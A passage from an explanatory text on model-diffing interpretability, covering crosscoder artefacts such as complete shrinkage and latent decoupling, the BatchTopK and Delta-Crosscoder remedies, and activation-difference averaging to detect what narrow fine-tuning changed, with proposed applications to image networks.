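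One cause is the penalty that keeps the number of active features low, which grows with the length of the directions. Suppose a feature has strength *s* in one of the models and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength *u*. It then minimises

$$(s-u)^2+\lambda u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\max\Big(0,\;s-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)$$

With λ = 1, the crosscoder shrinks a feature of strength 3 in the fine-tuned model to 2.5. If the same feature has strength 0.4 in the original model, the crosscoder shrinks it to 0 there, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Δ<sub>j</sub> is then 1, so the feature seems new.

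Minder and colleagues call the other artefact latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared feature as one entry with two directions, or as two entries, one for each model. The penalty adds up the lengths of all active directions, so it is the same either way. They found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each batch of inputs. Splitting a shared feature in two now takes two of those places, and nothing forces weak directions to zero. Minder and colleagues checked both versions by measuring how well each supposedly new feature helped reconstruct the original model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had assigned only to the conversational model failed the check, while most of those from BatchTopK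 passed.

BatchTopK's features also affected behaviour as expected. Minder and colleagues added features to the original model's activations and ran the result through the conversational model's later layers. Near the start of a reply, adding the half of the features with the highest Δ<sub>j</sub> closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the other half closed only 6%.

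Even so, the list is incomplete. Over whole replies, all the features together closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference. The method also can't tell a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs, because both models share the same feature strengths. This is a serious limitation for studies of fine-tuned image networks, where the question is often whether an arch detector now responds to something else.

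Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard for crosscoders. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that it often causes small changes that appear on few inputs. These add little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of features to represent common ones that both models share. Their version reserves 80% of its features for those that may differ and adds a term for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. In ten narrowly fine-tuned language models, it found features that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. Earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects.

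A simpler method did as well in their comparison. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the result over the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of 10,000 unrelated texts. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the average difference pointed to words such as "culinary". An automated investigator given these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only question the models.

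The traces mostly disappeared when the fine-tuning data also contained ordinary text. The paper therefore treats them as a likely form of overfitting and warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for broadly fine-tuned ones. For images, the same method would average the differences between an ImageNet network and its fine-tuned copy over unrelated photographs. It doesn't require training a list of features. Repeating it with some ImageNet photographs mixed into the fine-tuning data would show whether narrow image training leaves the same kind of trace.
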